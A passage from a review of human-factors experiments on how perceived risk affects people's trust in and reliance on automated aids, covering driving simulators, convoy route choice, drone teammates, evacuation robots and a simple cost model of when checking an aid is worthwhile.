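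The psychologists had expected the two groups to check equally at 70 metres, where a mistake would be serious. The gap narrowed from 0.94 standard deviations near the ground to 0.69 at 70 metres, but it did not close. Some people with a ready-made answer still skipped checks they had been told to make.

The evidence for the interaction is weaker than the tidy pattern suggests. Its F value of 4.17 was only just above the 5% significance threshold of about 3.99, and the matching interaction for decision time just missed significance (p = .051). The psychologists had also excluded three people as outliers because they never checked the aid's diagnosis in any trial. These three were the most reliant people in the sample, and height made no difference to their checking. If all three had the full-diagnosis aid, including them would have reduced the average effect of height in that group by about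 8%, which might have made the interaction non-significant. The finding that checking declined less at 70 metres is statistically stronger (F(3,189) = 5.35, p < .01).

### How the sense of danger faded

The Berlin psychologists also had participants rate the statement "Walking over the ramp felt risky" on a six-point scale after the first and last blocks at each height. Participants rated the ramp as riskier at 70 metres than at half a metre both times, and a longer questionnaire at the end, adapted from Chancey's, gave the same result. The sense of danger faded during the session, but mostly at 70 metres, since the ratings at half a metre began too low to fall much.

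In harmless laboratory tasks, people who receive a finished answer tend to check less than people who complete the answer themselves, and researchers worry that the same complacency could cause disasters in aviation, medicine or nuclear power. The Berlin psychologists concluded that such studies may exaggerate the problem, since real danger would make operators more careful. However, they expected this effect to weaken as people get used to the danger. Their participants had begun to get used to the hazard they faced within one session, and air traffic controllers work with hazards for years.

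Their own data complicate that prediction. As the session went on, the two heights felt closer in danger, yet the difference in how much people checked at each height grew among those with the full diagnosis. If checking followed how dangerous the ramp felt, that difference should have shrunk too. Perhaps everybody checked at first because the aid was new and the instructions were fresh, so danger had little further effect. People may then have learned to skip the readings more slowly at 70 metres than near the ground. If so, danger mainly delays complacency, but a single session is too short to show for how long.

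The aids never made a mistake, so the experiment also did not test whether the extra checks at 70 metres would have caught one. People can look at a reading without taking it in, especially when every earlier reading has agreed with the aid.

### Drivers in heavy rain

The driving study by Ebinger and colleagues is closer to the foggy motorway example. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving sat in a simulator whose automation steered and kept the set speed. This was conditional automation, which lets drivers do something else for a while, but they must take over when alerted. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet. The researchers reminded them that they remained responsible for safety and told them nothing about the system's limits.

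Participants first drove 33 kilometres of motorway in sunshine, then the same stretch in heavy rain and poor visibility. In the rain, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told participants that half their payment depended on how well they drove, though everyone eventually received the full amount. Eight times in each drive, a voice over the intercom asked drivers to rate how much they trusted the system "at the moment", from 1 to 7. The simulator logged each time they switched the automation off, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

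| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Number of takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were large and statistically significant. Drivers who watch the road when they could watch a video are checking the automation, so both measures of behaviour showed less reliance. However, the takeover figure counts how often drivers took over, not how long they drove by hand. A driver who took over once and drove by hand for ten minutes would appear more reliant than one who took over three times for a few seconds each.

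The high-risk drive also made the automation look worse, which could itself have lowered trust. A car that drifts towards the next lane gives its driver a reason to trust it less even on a dry road with no money at stake. The researchers asked about trust ten seconds and 90 seconds after each drift, so half of the ratings in the rain came from people who had just felt the car wander. The drifts could also explain the extra takeovers. Drivers took over two more times on average in a drive with four drifts, so taking the wheel at every other drift would account for the entire increase.

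A third drive in the same study supports the objection. The researchers left out the threat to people's pay and did not manipulate the danger of the surroundings, but they twice made the car swerve right into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by an average of 31% when this happened early in the drive and 35% when it happened late. By comparison, average trust was 34% lower in the rainy drive than in the sunny one. The comparison is loose because these swerves were far more violent and the swerve percentages come from ratings just before and just after a failure. Still, bad driving by the automation can evidently reduce trust by about that much on its own.

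*The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation on trust in an autonomous teammate, contains a similar contrast. As hypothesized, people trusted the teammate less if it had failed during their training, but the findings on whether trust falls as risk rises were mixed.

Ebinger and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They chose the small drifts because they are not critical events in themselves, only signs that an accident has become more likely, and a higher probability of harm is part of what risk means. Real bad weather also tends to degrade a car's automation at the same moment as it makes the road slippery, so the combination is realistic. If the question is whether drivers become more careful when conditions turn bad, their study gives good evidence that they do. (Everyone drove in sunshine first, but the researchers point out that practice usually increases trust, which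 should have worked against their result.)

The defence fails if the question is whether people rely less on an equally good machine when more is at stake. The Berlin experiment is a better test of this, because both aids were right every time at both heights. Its effect was also much smaller, which suggests that a good part of the change in the driving study came from how the car behaved.

### Whether danger changed the link with trust

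The Berlin participants changed their behaviour but not their trust, whereas trust and reliance both fell in the simulator. Both results fit what Stuck and Tomlinson report about situational and relational risk. Being seventy metres up gave the Berlin participants no reason to doubt the aid, but the drivers had good reason to doubt theirs when the car drifted. The trust questions may also have contributed to the difference. Drivers asked about their trust "at the moment" during a downpour probably answered with the downpour in mind, whereas the Berlin participants rated their aid after finishing a block of trials.

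The Berlin result supports the view that danger makes people careful regardless of how much they trust the machine better than the driving study does, because people checked more even though average trust did not fall. In the driving study, the rain and drifting may have led drivers to take over by lowering their trust in the car, or may have changed their trust and behaviour separately. Ebinger and colleagues favour a feedback loop in which trust guides reliance, but they acknowledge that earlier findings are mixed on whether drivers who trust the automation more watch the road less. In their third drive, trust kept recovering for some time after the swerves stopped, while drivers went back to their videos about as quickly as they had looked up.

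The Berlin psychologists went further and took their result as support for Chancey's argument that trust affects behaviour in the laboratory only when performance has consequences. Their averages do not show this. Suppose that half the participants trust the aid a lot and half only a little, and that they check 60% of the readings on average near the ground and 75% high up. Very different patterns could lie behind those two averages, as these invented figures show:

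| What danger does | Checking by people with low trust | Checking by people with high trust | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone more careful | 70% → 85% | 50% → 65% | 20 points at both heights |
| Makes trust matter more | 62% → 90% | 58% → 60% | 4 → 30 points |
| Makes trust matter less | 80% → 80% | 40% → 70% | 40 → 10 points |

In every row, average trust is the same at both heights, and checking increases by 15 points. Only the middle row fits Chancey's argument. We would expect the bottom row if people who distrust the aid already check nearly as much as they ever will, so that only those who trust it can check much more. The psychologists found an interaction between height and the type of aid, but to choose between the rows they would need the interaction between height and trust.

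Similarly, the driving figures don't show that each one-point drop in trust leads to one more takeover. Trust fell by about two points and takeovers rose by two, but anything else that differed between the drives could also have affected these numbers. A test of whether risk changes the link between trust and takeovers would compare more trusting and less trusting drivers on the same road, once in sunshine and once in rain.

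Both teams measured trust and behaviour in the same people at both levels of risk, so they have the data for such a comparison. But the Berlin group that had room to change included only 34 people, and the simulator study had 40 drivers, so the teams would probably detect only a very strong pattern.

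## The view that higher risk makes people lean on the machine more

On this view, people under threat turn to the source they think is most accurate or, when they are already stretched, to the one that takes the least effort. That source is often a machine. A pharmacist who recalculates a chemotherapy dose by hand assumes that her arithmetic is a good check on the computer's, but at the end of a night shift she may doubt that. If she thinks the computer is less likely to make a mistake than she is, the seriousness of an error gives her a reason to follow the computer.

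On this view, most people rely on the machine more when risk is high. The effect on the link between trust and reliance is less clear. If risk pushes everyone towards the machine, nearly everyone may follow it, and differences in trust will matter less. But if risk makes people choose more carefully between sources, their reliance should depend more on how much they trust the machine compared with the alternative, which may be a colleague or themselves.

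The argument holds only if people believe that machines are more accurate than humans. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a human adviser is more accurate should turn to the human when the risk rises. Lyons and Stokes (2011), whose experiment is the main evidence for the view, report in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* that earlier research had found a bias towards believing machines are more accurate. Psychologists call a strong form of this belief, that machines will hardly ever be wrong, the perfect automation schema. But Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent studies contradict it.

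### A human adviser against a map

Lyons and Stokes, who worked for the US Air Force, asked 40 people to choose a route for a military convoy. A human adviser explicitly recommended one route, and an automated map gave information that could point to a different one. The potential for attack was low, moderate or high in the three scenarios. Lyons and Stokes recorded whether participants followed the human and asked how much they intended to rely on the human relative to the automation.

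Participants followed the human less when risk was high, but their stated intentions did not differ. Lyons and Stokes wrote that this drop suggested more reliance on the automation. Hoff and Bashir took it as a sign that people generally lean towards automation when risk is high.

That inference has a gap, because people who stop following a human adviser need not start following a machine. In a later version of the task, participants had three routes: one that the map favoured, one that the human recommended, and one that neither supported. Suppose that at low risk 50% of people follow the human, 40% follow the map and 10% take the third route. If only 30% follow the human at high risk, reliance on the map may have risen to 60%. It may equally have stayed at 40%, with the other 20% of people now on the third route. (These figures are invented.)

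The map was also an unusual aid. In the later version, it showed where bombs had been found and where insurgents were active, and indicated a preferred route only by showing the fewest dangers near it. Someone who took that route may have reasoned from the record of attacks, as they could have with a paper map, rather than deferred to a machine.

The Berlin psychologists also object that the human gave no reasons for his choice and that, in the high-risk scenario, his route always contradicted the record of previous attacks. Participants could therefore have stopped following him without any preference for machines. Suppose that his word alone makes his route four times as likely as the map's to be the safer one. If the attack record favours the map's route by two to one, the odds are still two to one for his route. If the record favours the map's route by eight to one, the odds are two to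 one against his. A person would then switch to the map's route in the second case even if their trust in both sources had not changed.

Participants' answers about their intentions fit this explanation fairly well. If danger had made them prefer machines in general, we would expect some of that preference to show in their answers, whereas a reaction to the particular routes in front of them would not need to affect their general intentions. However, an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a small change.

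### The same task with more people

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) starts from a 2002 accident involving a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The planes were on course to collide, and their automated systems instructed one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The pilot instructed to climb instead obeyed an air traffic controller who told him to descend, and the planes collided. The accident shows that a pilot in extreme danger may follow a human over a machine, though one case cannot establish a tendency.

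The researchers gave the convoy task to 126 students, whose average age was 19. Each student made one decision online after seeing the map and a 30-second video in which an intelligence officer recommended a different route. The students then rated their trust in each source, their workload and, in a single question, the risk of the situation. The researchers compared students who perceived more risk with those who perceived less, but did not vary the risk itself.

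Students who perceived more risk trusted the human officer more (β = .23, p = .004). After allowing for workload and general readiness to trust, students one standard deviation higher in perceived risk tended to be about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in trust in the officer. General readiness to trust was a much stronger predictor (β = .50). Perceived risk did not predict trust in the map. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (β = −.25), which fits poorly with the idea that busy people favour the machine because it is less tiring.

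*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, a companion paper by Pearson, Welk and colleagues, also reports which routes the same students chose. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant, and neither perceived risk nor workload was significantly related to the choice. The larger study therefore found a difference in trust but no significant difference in behaviour, whereas Lyons and Stokes found that behaviour changed even though stated intentions did not.

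The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Pearson and colleagues also question the design of the earlier study by Lyons and Stokes. Each participant in it went through all three scenarios, and the human's recommendations may not have been consistent, so strange advice in one scenario could have made people ignore him in the next. Pearson and colleagues' own study avoids that problem but gives weaker evidence of cause and effect, because it did not vary the risk directly, as Lyons and Stokes did. The students rated trust and risk after choosing, and someone who had just sent a convoy down the officer's route had a motive to think well of him. The officer's warning might also have made the situation feel dangerous and the officer seem knowledgeable.

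A more recent experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), which compared advice from a human and from an AI system, also favoured the human. Trust in the AI fell relative to trust in the human when the risk was high. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reports that behaviour shifted only partly, and less than the trust ratings did.

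### Soldiers who ignored both sources

*Leading the Convoy*, a conference abstract, compares the 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The soldiers were more likely than the students to take the route that neither source recommended (z = 2.5, p = .011), a result just under the .0125 threshold the researchers had set to account for running several tests. The soldiers were less likely to follow the map (p = .11) or the officer (p = .7), but neither difference was significant.

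The soldiers also perceived less risk, with an average rating of 3.14 against the students' 4.52, and reported a lower workload. (Pearson and colleagues describe the risk question as having five possible answers, but the spread of the ratings is too wide for that, so it probably had seven.)

This comparison supports the view only weakly. The group that perceived less danger also used the map less, but that difference in use could easily be chance, and the groups also differed in age and training. Experience may have made the soldiers both calmer about the convoy and more willing to rely on their own judgement. The comparison is more useful for interpreting the earlier experiment, because it shows that some people reject both sources. A fall in reliance on the human therefore does not necessarily mean that people relied more on the machine.

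### Threat combined with a harder task

If people under pressure rely on whatever saves effort, risk should have its largest effect when they are busy. *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019), mentioned earlier, comes closest to testing this.

Forty people used a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while they watched four engine gauges. A warning system helped with the gauges. In each 20-minute block it gave 14 genuine alarms and six false ones, and it never missed a fault. Everyone did one block with an easier version of the joystick task and one with a harder one. Half of them were threatened with having to repeat the session. On a scale from 5 to 60, the threatened group rated the risk at 44 on average and the others at 30.

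Participants filled in Chancey's trust questionnaire halfway through each block. Two of the 40 had problems with the eye tracker, so the analysis covers 38. These are the average scores for trust based on the system's performance:

| | Easier joystick task | Harder joystick task |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the session | 45.2 | 48.5 |

The threatened group trusted the system about one point less than the other group with the easier task, but nearly six points more with the harder one. Sato and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 4.6 for this interaction, meaning the data were 4.6 times as likely with an interaction as without one. This is moderate evidence for a small effect. Scores for trust based on how the system worked showed a similar but weaker pattern, and scores for trust in its purpose showed none.

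The paper's title says that trust increases under high workload and risk, but about half of the interaction comes from a fall in trust among people who faced no threat. Neither the rise in one group nor the fall in the other had much support on its own (Bayes factors of 1.88 and 0.75, where 1 means no evidence either way). An earlier experiment with an equally reliable system and no threat had also found lower trust when the joystick task was harder. Sato and colleagues suspected that participants who faced no threat had stopped watching the system closely and therefore misjudged it. If so, the threat may have kept people attentive enough to see how well the system worked, which is almost the opposite of leaning on it. But the threat did not clearly change where people looked, so this explanation also lacks support.

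Participants also did not rate their workload as high in the "high workload" condition. Their average rating was 51.7 on a scale from 6 to 126, compared with 49.8 in the easier version. They looked back at the joystick task more often when it was harder, so the change affected their attention somewhat, but it did not make them feel noticeably busier.

Most importantly, the higher ratings came without any clear change in behaviour. Participants had limited scope to rely on the system, because after a genuine alarm they still had to look at the gauges to find the one that needed correcting. The experiment is therefore some evidence that risk can raise people's ratings of an aid, but very little evidence about whether they use it more.

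### Money at stake with an autonomous teammate

*The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, Kelly Satterfield's dissertation at George Mason University, reports mixed findings from two studies. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force from the same university, describes an experiment that matches the first study.

Thirty people each received $50 and played a seven-minute air-defence simulation. Those in the low-risk group would lose $10 if they scored below a set level, and those in the high-risk group would lose $40. Shaw chose the larger sum because earlier research had found that people are averse to losses of at least that size. Each participant commanded four drones and defended one zone, while an autonomous teammate commanded four more and defended another. Participants could also cross into the teammate's zone to destroy enemies.

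The scoring discouraged needless interference. A more valuable enemy in the teammate's zone was worth 50 points if the teammate destroyed it, but only 30 if the participant did. If the enemy reached the no-fly zone that both were protecting, the participant lost 30. If *p* is the chance that the teammate fails to stop the enemy, leaving it to the teammate is worth 50(1 − *p*) − 30*p* points on average, or 50 − 80*p*, compared with 30 for a successful intervention. Intervening is better when *p* is above one quarter, if it works and the participant's own zone does not suffer. The break-even point is the same for the less valuable enemies, because they were worth half as much in every case, and it does not depend on whether the participant stands to lose $10 or $40.

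Participants nevertheless intervened more when they had $40 to lose, and so relied on the teammate less. Fewer enemies reached the no-fly zone in that group, but its scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people in risky situations may rely too little on automation and create unnecessary work for themselves. But some of the interventions may have been sensible. More enemies got through from the teammate's side than from the participant's, and with only 30 participants, the study could have missed a real advantage in the scores.

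Shaw treats interventions as a behavioural measure of trust, and so reports that trust differs when risk is high. But interventions strictly measure reliance. With $40 at stake, participants may have trusted the teammate just as much and intervened more to be safe. The result still goes against the view that people lean on machines more under threat, and is some of the better evidence that they rely on them less. It may differ from the convoy result because participants in the air-defence game could do the teammate's job themselves, whereas nobody choosing a convoy route could go and look for bombs.

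### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent emergency. The robot first guided each participant in an ordinary navigation task, performing badly for half of them. A few minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and participants had to decide whether to follow the same robot out. All 26 followed it, which surprised the researchers.

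This shows that people may follow a machine in an emergency after watching it fail, but nobody faced the same choice without smoke and alarms, so we can't tell whether the emergency made them more willing to follow it. People might follow a guide robot in a fire for the same reasons they would follow it on an ordinary day. About 13 people had seen the robot do badly, and if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 followed it. Everyone also behaved alike, so there were no differences in behavior for trust to explain.

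Later work has kept the main finding but made the explanation less certain. Wagner (2024), one of the original researchers, reported in the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people still tend to rely on evacuation robots when they should not, and raised the possibility that instinctive reactions to danger influence these decisions. Someone who runs after the nearest moving guide may not have judged how good it is. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust*, a 2017 conference paper, defines overtrust as trust that does not match the true risk of the situation or of the party trusted. To identify overtrust in that sense, researchers need to know what people thought of the robot as well as where they went.

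People do seem to notice when a machine fails. In *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?*, participants made a series of hurried decisions in a simulated drive around a college campus, and a mistake by the AI driver at the start significantly affected their trust. Perhaps the people who had seen the robot fail also trusted it less, but followed it because smoke and alarms left them little time to think of an alternative.

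### Where more reliance has been shown

Sorting the experiments by what they measured leaves the view with less support than its reputation suggests:

| Experiment | What went with higher risk | Did people rely more on the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyons and Stokes | Less reliance on the human | Possibly, but only by inference |
| Pearson and colleagues | Higher trust in the human | No significant difference |
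| Sato and colleagues | Higher trust in the aid, with the harder task only | No clear change |
| Shaw | More interventions in the teammate's zone | No, they relied on it less |
| Georgia Tech | Everyone followed the robot | Unknown, as there was no calm comparison |

None of these experiments directly shows that higher risk makes people rely more on a machine. The convoy result comes closest, but it could have arisen because the human's advice looked worse as the danger grew. It is still reasonable to make the narrower claim that people may turn to a machine they would otherwise have ignored when danger gives them reason to doubt the alternative or leaves them without one. If so, to predict what people will do, experimenters would need to measure not only trust in the machine but also what alternatives people have and how much they trust them.

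Pearson and colleagues recorded each student's trust in the officer and in the map, the risk the student perceived, and the route the student chose. They could therefore check whether the difference between the two trust ratings predicted the choice better among students who perceived more risk, but neither of their papers reports this analysis. Because the students gave the ratings after choosing, even a clear result would not show whether trust influenced the choice or the choice influenced trust.

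## Whether the danger comes from the situation or from the machine

The three views disagree partly because their supporters picture different dangers. Those who expect people to take back control are usually thinking of a machine that might fail, while those who expect people to rely on the machine are thinking of surroundings that people can't handle alone. Perhaps people rely less on an aid when the danger comes from the aid itself and more when it comes from anywhere else. The experiments that separate the two kinds of danger support only part of this explanation.

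### Measuring the two kinds of risk

A driver who tells a researcher that a trip through fog was very risky may mean that the road was dangerous for anybody, or that this particular car should not have been driving on it. Researchers can separate the two meanings by asking about more specific statements, such as "Anyone would be in danger on this road" and "Letting this car drive would put me in danger" (both invented). Rachel Stuck, who led the Stuck and Tomlinson review, developed and validated scales for situational and relational risk in her 2020 doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech.

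*No Risk No Trust* (2019) applied the same distinction to highly automated driving. The researchers first designed nine driving scenarios to find out what makes people perceive each kind of risk. Participants judged risk by the type of traffic and by whether vehicles behaved abnormally. In a second study, the researchers varied the danger of the situation and what they told participants in advance about the automation's reliability. Participants trusted the automation most, and saw the least relational risk in it, when the situation was safe and they had been told the automation was highly reliable.

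The situation therefore seems to have affected what people thought of the machine. This is reasonable, because relational risk includes how bad the machine's mistakes would be, and a car that drifts out of its lane does more harm on a crowded road than on an empty one. But a result for the best combination does not separate the effect of the situation from that of the advance information.

Some trust questionnaires also make the trust score depend partly on situational risk. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a six-item scale with one item about risk. A driver who finds the road more dangerous may score lower on such a scale even if their opinion of the automation has not changed.

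Other evidence suggests that people distinguish fairly well between faults in the machine and difficulties on the road. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) cites a finding that people lost more trust in an automated vehicle after internal errors, such as a faulty sensor, than after external ones, such as a roadblock. In *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation*, drivers used cars that could steer and keep their speed but needed constant supervision. They used the automation less in unstable traffic and on roundabouts, yet driving conditions did not affect how they rated their trust in it. The drivers overruled the steering about three times a minute, so they may have used it less on roundabouts because it steered badly there.

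A driver's behaviour often doesn't show which kind of risk caused it. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (2022) examined how people reacted when other vehicles merged or braked, and found that pressing the brake was a good indicator of both high perceived risk and low trust. A driver may brake because another car has cut in, because the automation is responding too slowly, or for both reasons.

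### Fog and false alarms

For *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2018), Petersen, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed an experiment to vary the two kinds of risk separately and test whether each moderates the link between trust and reliance. They called risk from the automation "internal" and risk from the driving situation "external", which correspond roughly to relational and situational risk. Based on earlier research, they expected internal risk to lower trust but make it more important. They expected external risk to raise both trust and reliance, because people who feel vulnerable may look for something to depend on.

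Thirty-six licensed drivers, averaging about 23 years old, used a simulator whose automation kept the car in its lane, held its speed and braked in an emergency, but could not steer around obstacles. Ten times in each drive, the car approached a stopped vehicle. About eight seconds before the car reached it, a voice announced the vehicle and said "take control now" if it was in the driver's lane or "no action needed" if it was not. Meanwhile, drivers searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among many Os. They earned a point for each Q and lost 25 points for each collision or emergency stop, and the best scorers in each condition won cash.

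Each participant completed four drives of about ten minutes, in clear air or fog and with warnings that were right 100% or 70% of the time. All the errors were false alarms. The researchers placed them at the second, third and fifth encounters because early failures affect trust more than late ones. After each drive, participants answered five questions about the automation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average of their answers was their trust score.

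The preliminary results covered only trust among the 27 people who had answered online. Unreliable warnings lowered their trust, while fog barely changed it. Petersen and colleagues had also asked how risky each drive felt but did not report the answers, so it is unclear whether the fog seemed dangerous.

Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues reported the moderation results three years later, in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior* (2021). Their 37 drivers took part in an experiment with the same design, and probably in the same experiment. Again, unreliable warnings lowered trust, and poor visibility had no significant effect on it. Trust also rose over time if the system was reliable.

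Azevedo-Sa and colleagues related trust to how much drivers watched the road, called monitoring, and to their performance on the other task, which should improve when drivers leave more of the driving to the car. In *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, a plan for a later experiment, the same group (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) describe the monitoring ratio as their most important measure of trusting behaviour. The ratio is the time a driver spends looking at the driving scene divided by the time spent looking elsewhere, so someone who watches the road for 40 seconds of every minute has a ratio of 2.

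Drivers who trusted the automation more did better on the other task and monitored the road less. The two kinds of risk changed these links as follows:

| Source of risk | Link between trust and performance on the other task | Link between trust and watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable warnings | Weaker | No significant change |
| Poor visibility | No significant change | Weaker |

Where risk changed the link between trust and reliance, the link became weaker. We would expect the opposite if danger makes trust matter, and Petersen and colleagues had predicted the opposite for internal risk. The study is one of the few direct tests of moderation, so its result deserves considerable weight, although each kind of risk affected only one of the two measures.

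The effect of fog has at least two possible explanations. Drivers who trusted the car may have started to watch the road as closely as those who did not, because the drive felt more dangerous. Alternatively, drivers who distrusted it may have watched less because they could see so little. Petersen and colleagues report that a stopped vehicle came into view about 14 seconds before the car reached it in clear air, well before the warning, and about seven seconds before in fog, just after the warning began. Drivers who looked up before the warning could therefore learn something useful in clear air but not in fog. Average monitoring should have risen in fog if the first explanation is right and fallen if the second is right.

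The effect of unreliable warnings is harder to interpret. A false alarm told everyone to take control, which left them less time for the search task however much they trusted the car. This alone could have reduced the advantage of trusting drivers. Also, two of the five trust questions in the preliminary report asked whether the automation allowed "safe multi-tasking". A driver who had just found a lot of Qs had good reason to agree. If the journal paper used the same ratings, part of the link between trust and performance came from the questions themselves.

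The experiment also may not have created much danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that false alarms can be a nuisance, whereas misses can lead to crashes. The experiment had no misses, so even a driver who looked up only when the voice spoke would have received a warning about every stopped vehicle. The researchers varied the quality of the warnings and how well drivers could see. Fog left less time to react, but drivers always lost 25 points for a collision.

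For their later experiment, Zhao and colleagues planned to recruit 80 people, include misses as well as false alarms, and offer bonuses of up to $35. They would vary external risk by making the road either straight or curvy. They expected errors to lower trust less on curvy roads, because drivers would be more forgiving when the car had a harder job.

### Deciding whether to delegate a delivery

*Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021), a study at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, varied who or what a machine might harm. Forty-three people each decided 108 times whether to send a package by an automated vehicle or have it delivered manually. The vehicle was a forklift in a warehouse, a delivery vehicle in a city, or a hospital robot carrying a liver to an operating room. Its past record implied that it was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable. Manual delivery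 always succeeded, but the company had to pay staff to do it.

In some trials, valuable property, people or both were near the automated vehicle. The risk was relational because only the automated vehicle could cause damage, though it looks situational because it came from the surroundings. Participants could remove it entirely by choosing manual delivery.

Participants delegated 64% of deliveries when the vehicle could damage only itself, 73% when it could damage property, 36% when it could injure people, and 42% when it could do both. Several said in interviews that no amount of money could justify an injury. Location mattered much less, as participants delegated 56% of deliveries in the warehouse and 52% in the hospital.

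Reliability had a large effect. Participants delegated 27% of deliveries to a vehicle that was 60% reliable, 45% to one that was 80% reliable and 89% to one that was 100% reliable. Liehner and colleagues also found a significant interaction between risk and reliability (F(6,252) = 13.46, p < .001). Because everyone saw every combination equally often, it is possible to work out approximate averages from the percentages they report:

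| Who could get hurt | Delegated at 60% or 80% reliability | Delegated at 100% reliability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54% | 97% | 43 points |
| People nearby | 18% | 82% | 64 points |

The vehicle's record thus mattered more when the vehicle could injure someone. If people's trust followed the record, as well-calibrated trust would, the Aachen result suggests that danger makes people's opinion of a machine matter more. The Michigan results suggest the opposite.

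Participants did not simply maximise profit. Manual delivery paid 10% more than the expected profit from automation in about half the trials and 10% less in the rest, so someone who cared only about profit would have delegated about half the time at every level of reliability. Participants may not have calculated the expected profit. The screen showed what each option would earn if it succeeded. With a vehicle that was 60% reliable, it might have shown $3,000 for automation and $1,980 for manual delivery, even though automation would earn only $1,800 on average.

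It is unclear why participants delegated more when property was at risk than when no property was there. Some said that they considered property damage negligible and often took more risks in those trials, but that does not explain the difference. The planned comparisons did not test this difference separately, so it supports only tentative conclusions.

### When checking is worth the cost

A simple cost model can explain how both patterns might arise. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) took a similar approach in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, using ideas from game theory to build a risk-based framework for trust. They reported that their experiments partly supported the framework and partly conflicted with it.

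Suppose a person believes that an aid is right with probability *p*. An error costs *L*, and checking costs *c* and catches every error. If the person follows the aid without checking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)·*L*. If they check, they pay *c* whether or not the aid was right. They should therefore check when

(1 − p)·L > c

which means that they should follow the aid unchecked only when

p > 1 − c/L

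Here *p* stands in for trust, although trust as an attitude involves more than an estimate of probability. With a checking cost of 2, two people who believe that the aid is right 90% and 99% of the time would behave like this:

| Cost of an error (*L*) | Lowest *p* for following unchecked | Person with *p* = 0.90 | Person with *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | Follows | Follows |
| 100 | 0.98 | Checks | Follows |
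| 1,000 | 0.998 | Checks | Checks |

The two people act alike when the loss from an error is small or very large. They differ only when it is between 20 and 200. Trust may therefore predict behaviour best at moderate stakes, as it did in the softened version of the rule from Mayer and colleagues. The cost model gives this result without putting trust and risk on the same scale.

The range of middling stakes depends on how much effort a check takes. If checking cost 20 instead of 2, the two people would differ when an error cost between 200 and 2,000. Glancing at the road takes little effort, so nearly all drivers may look up even when the stakes are fairly low. If checking a diagnosis means ordering another scan, the stakes may have to be much higher before nearly all doctors check.

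At the highest stakes in the table, beliefs about the aid's accuracy still determine what people do, but the differences that matter are tiny. Someone who thinks the aid is right 99.9% of the time would follow it, while someone who thinks 99.7% would check. Both might well rate their trust in it as seven out of seven on a questionnaire. A researcher could then find no link between trust and reliance only because the scale was too coarse to detect it.

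In this model, a more dangerous situation raises *L*, while a less dependable aid lowers *p*. Take a person with a *p* of 0.99 who follows the aid when the loss from an error is 100. If the loss rises to 1,000, they start to check although they trust the aid as much as before. If the loss stays at 100 but their *p* falls to 0.90, they also start to check, because they trust the aid less. We could distinguish the two cases only by the person's trust ratings. In the Berlin experiment on the tall mast, people with a full diagnosis checked more when they were high up although average trust did not change, as the model predicts when *L* rises. In the rainy simulator drive by Ebinger and colleagues, the car drifted and more was at stake, so both *p* and *L* may have changed.

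The model also explains the Aachen interaction quite well if we treat manual delivery as a check, since it costs money and prevents every accident. When only property is at risk, a vehicle that is 80% reliable may be good enough. When people could be injured, *L* is so large that only a vehicle with a perfect record comes near the threshold. Even then, participants delegated only 82% of deliveries, which makes sense if some doubted that a perfect record guaranteed a safe trip.

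To explain the Michigan fog result, the model needs one change, because looking at a foggy road does not reveal every danger. If a check catches only a share *q* of errors, it is worth less, and the person should follow the aid unchecked when

p > 1 − c/(q·L)

With a checking cost of 2 and an error cost of 100, the threshold falls from 0.98 when checks catch every error to 0.80 when they catch only one in ten. The person with a *p* of 0.90 would then check in clear air but not in fog, while the person with a *p* of 0.99 would check in neither. Fog would remove the difference in their behavior by making checks less useful, so the more suspicious person would stop checking. A large enough rise in *L* would also remove it, but by making both people check.

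### When checking is not an option

Often a person has to choose between following the aid and relying entirely on their own judgement. Suppose they believe that the aid is right with probability *p*, that they would be right with probability *h*, and that an error by either would cause a loss *L*. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)·*L* if they follow the aid and (1 − *h*)·*L* if they act alone. The *L* cancels when the two are compared, so they should follow the aid whenever *p* is greater than *h*, however serious an error would be.

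Imagine a driver who judges the road correctly 98% of the time in clear air and 85% of the time in fog, with an aid that is right 92% of the time in both. The expected losses are:

| Conditions | Cost of an error | Expected loss with the aid | Expected loss alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 8 | 2 | Alone |
| Clear | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | Alone |
| Fog | 100 | 8 | 15 | Aid |
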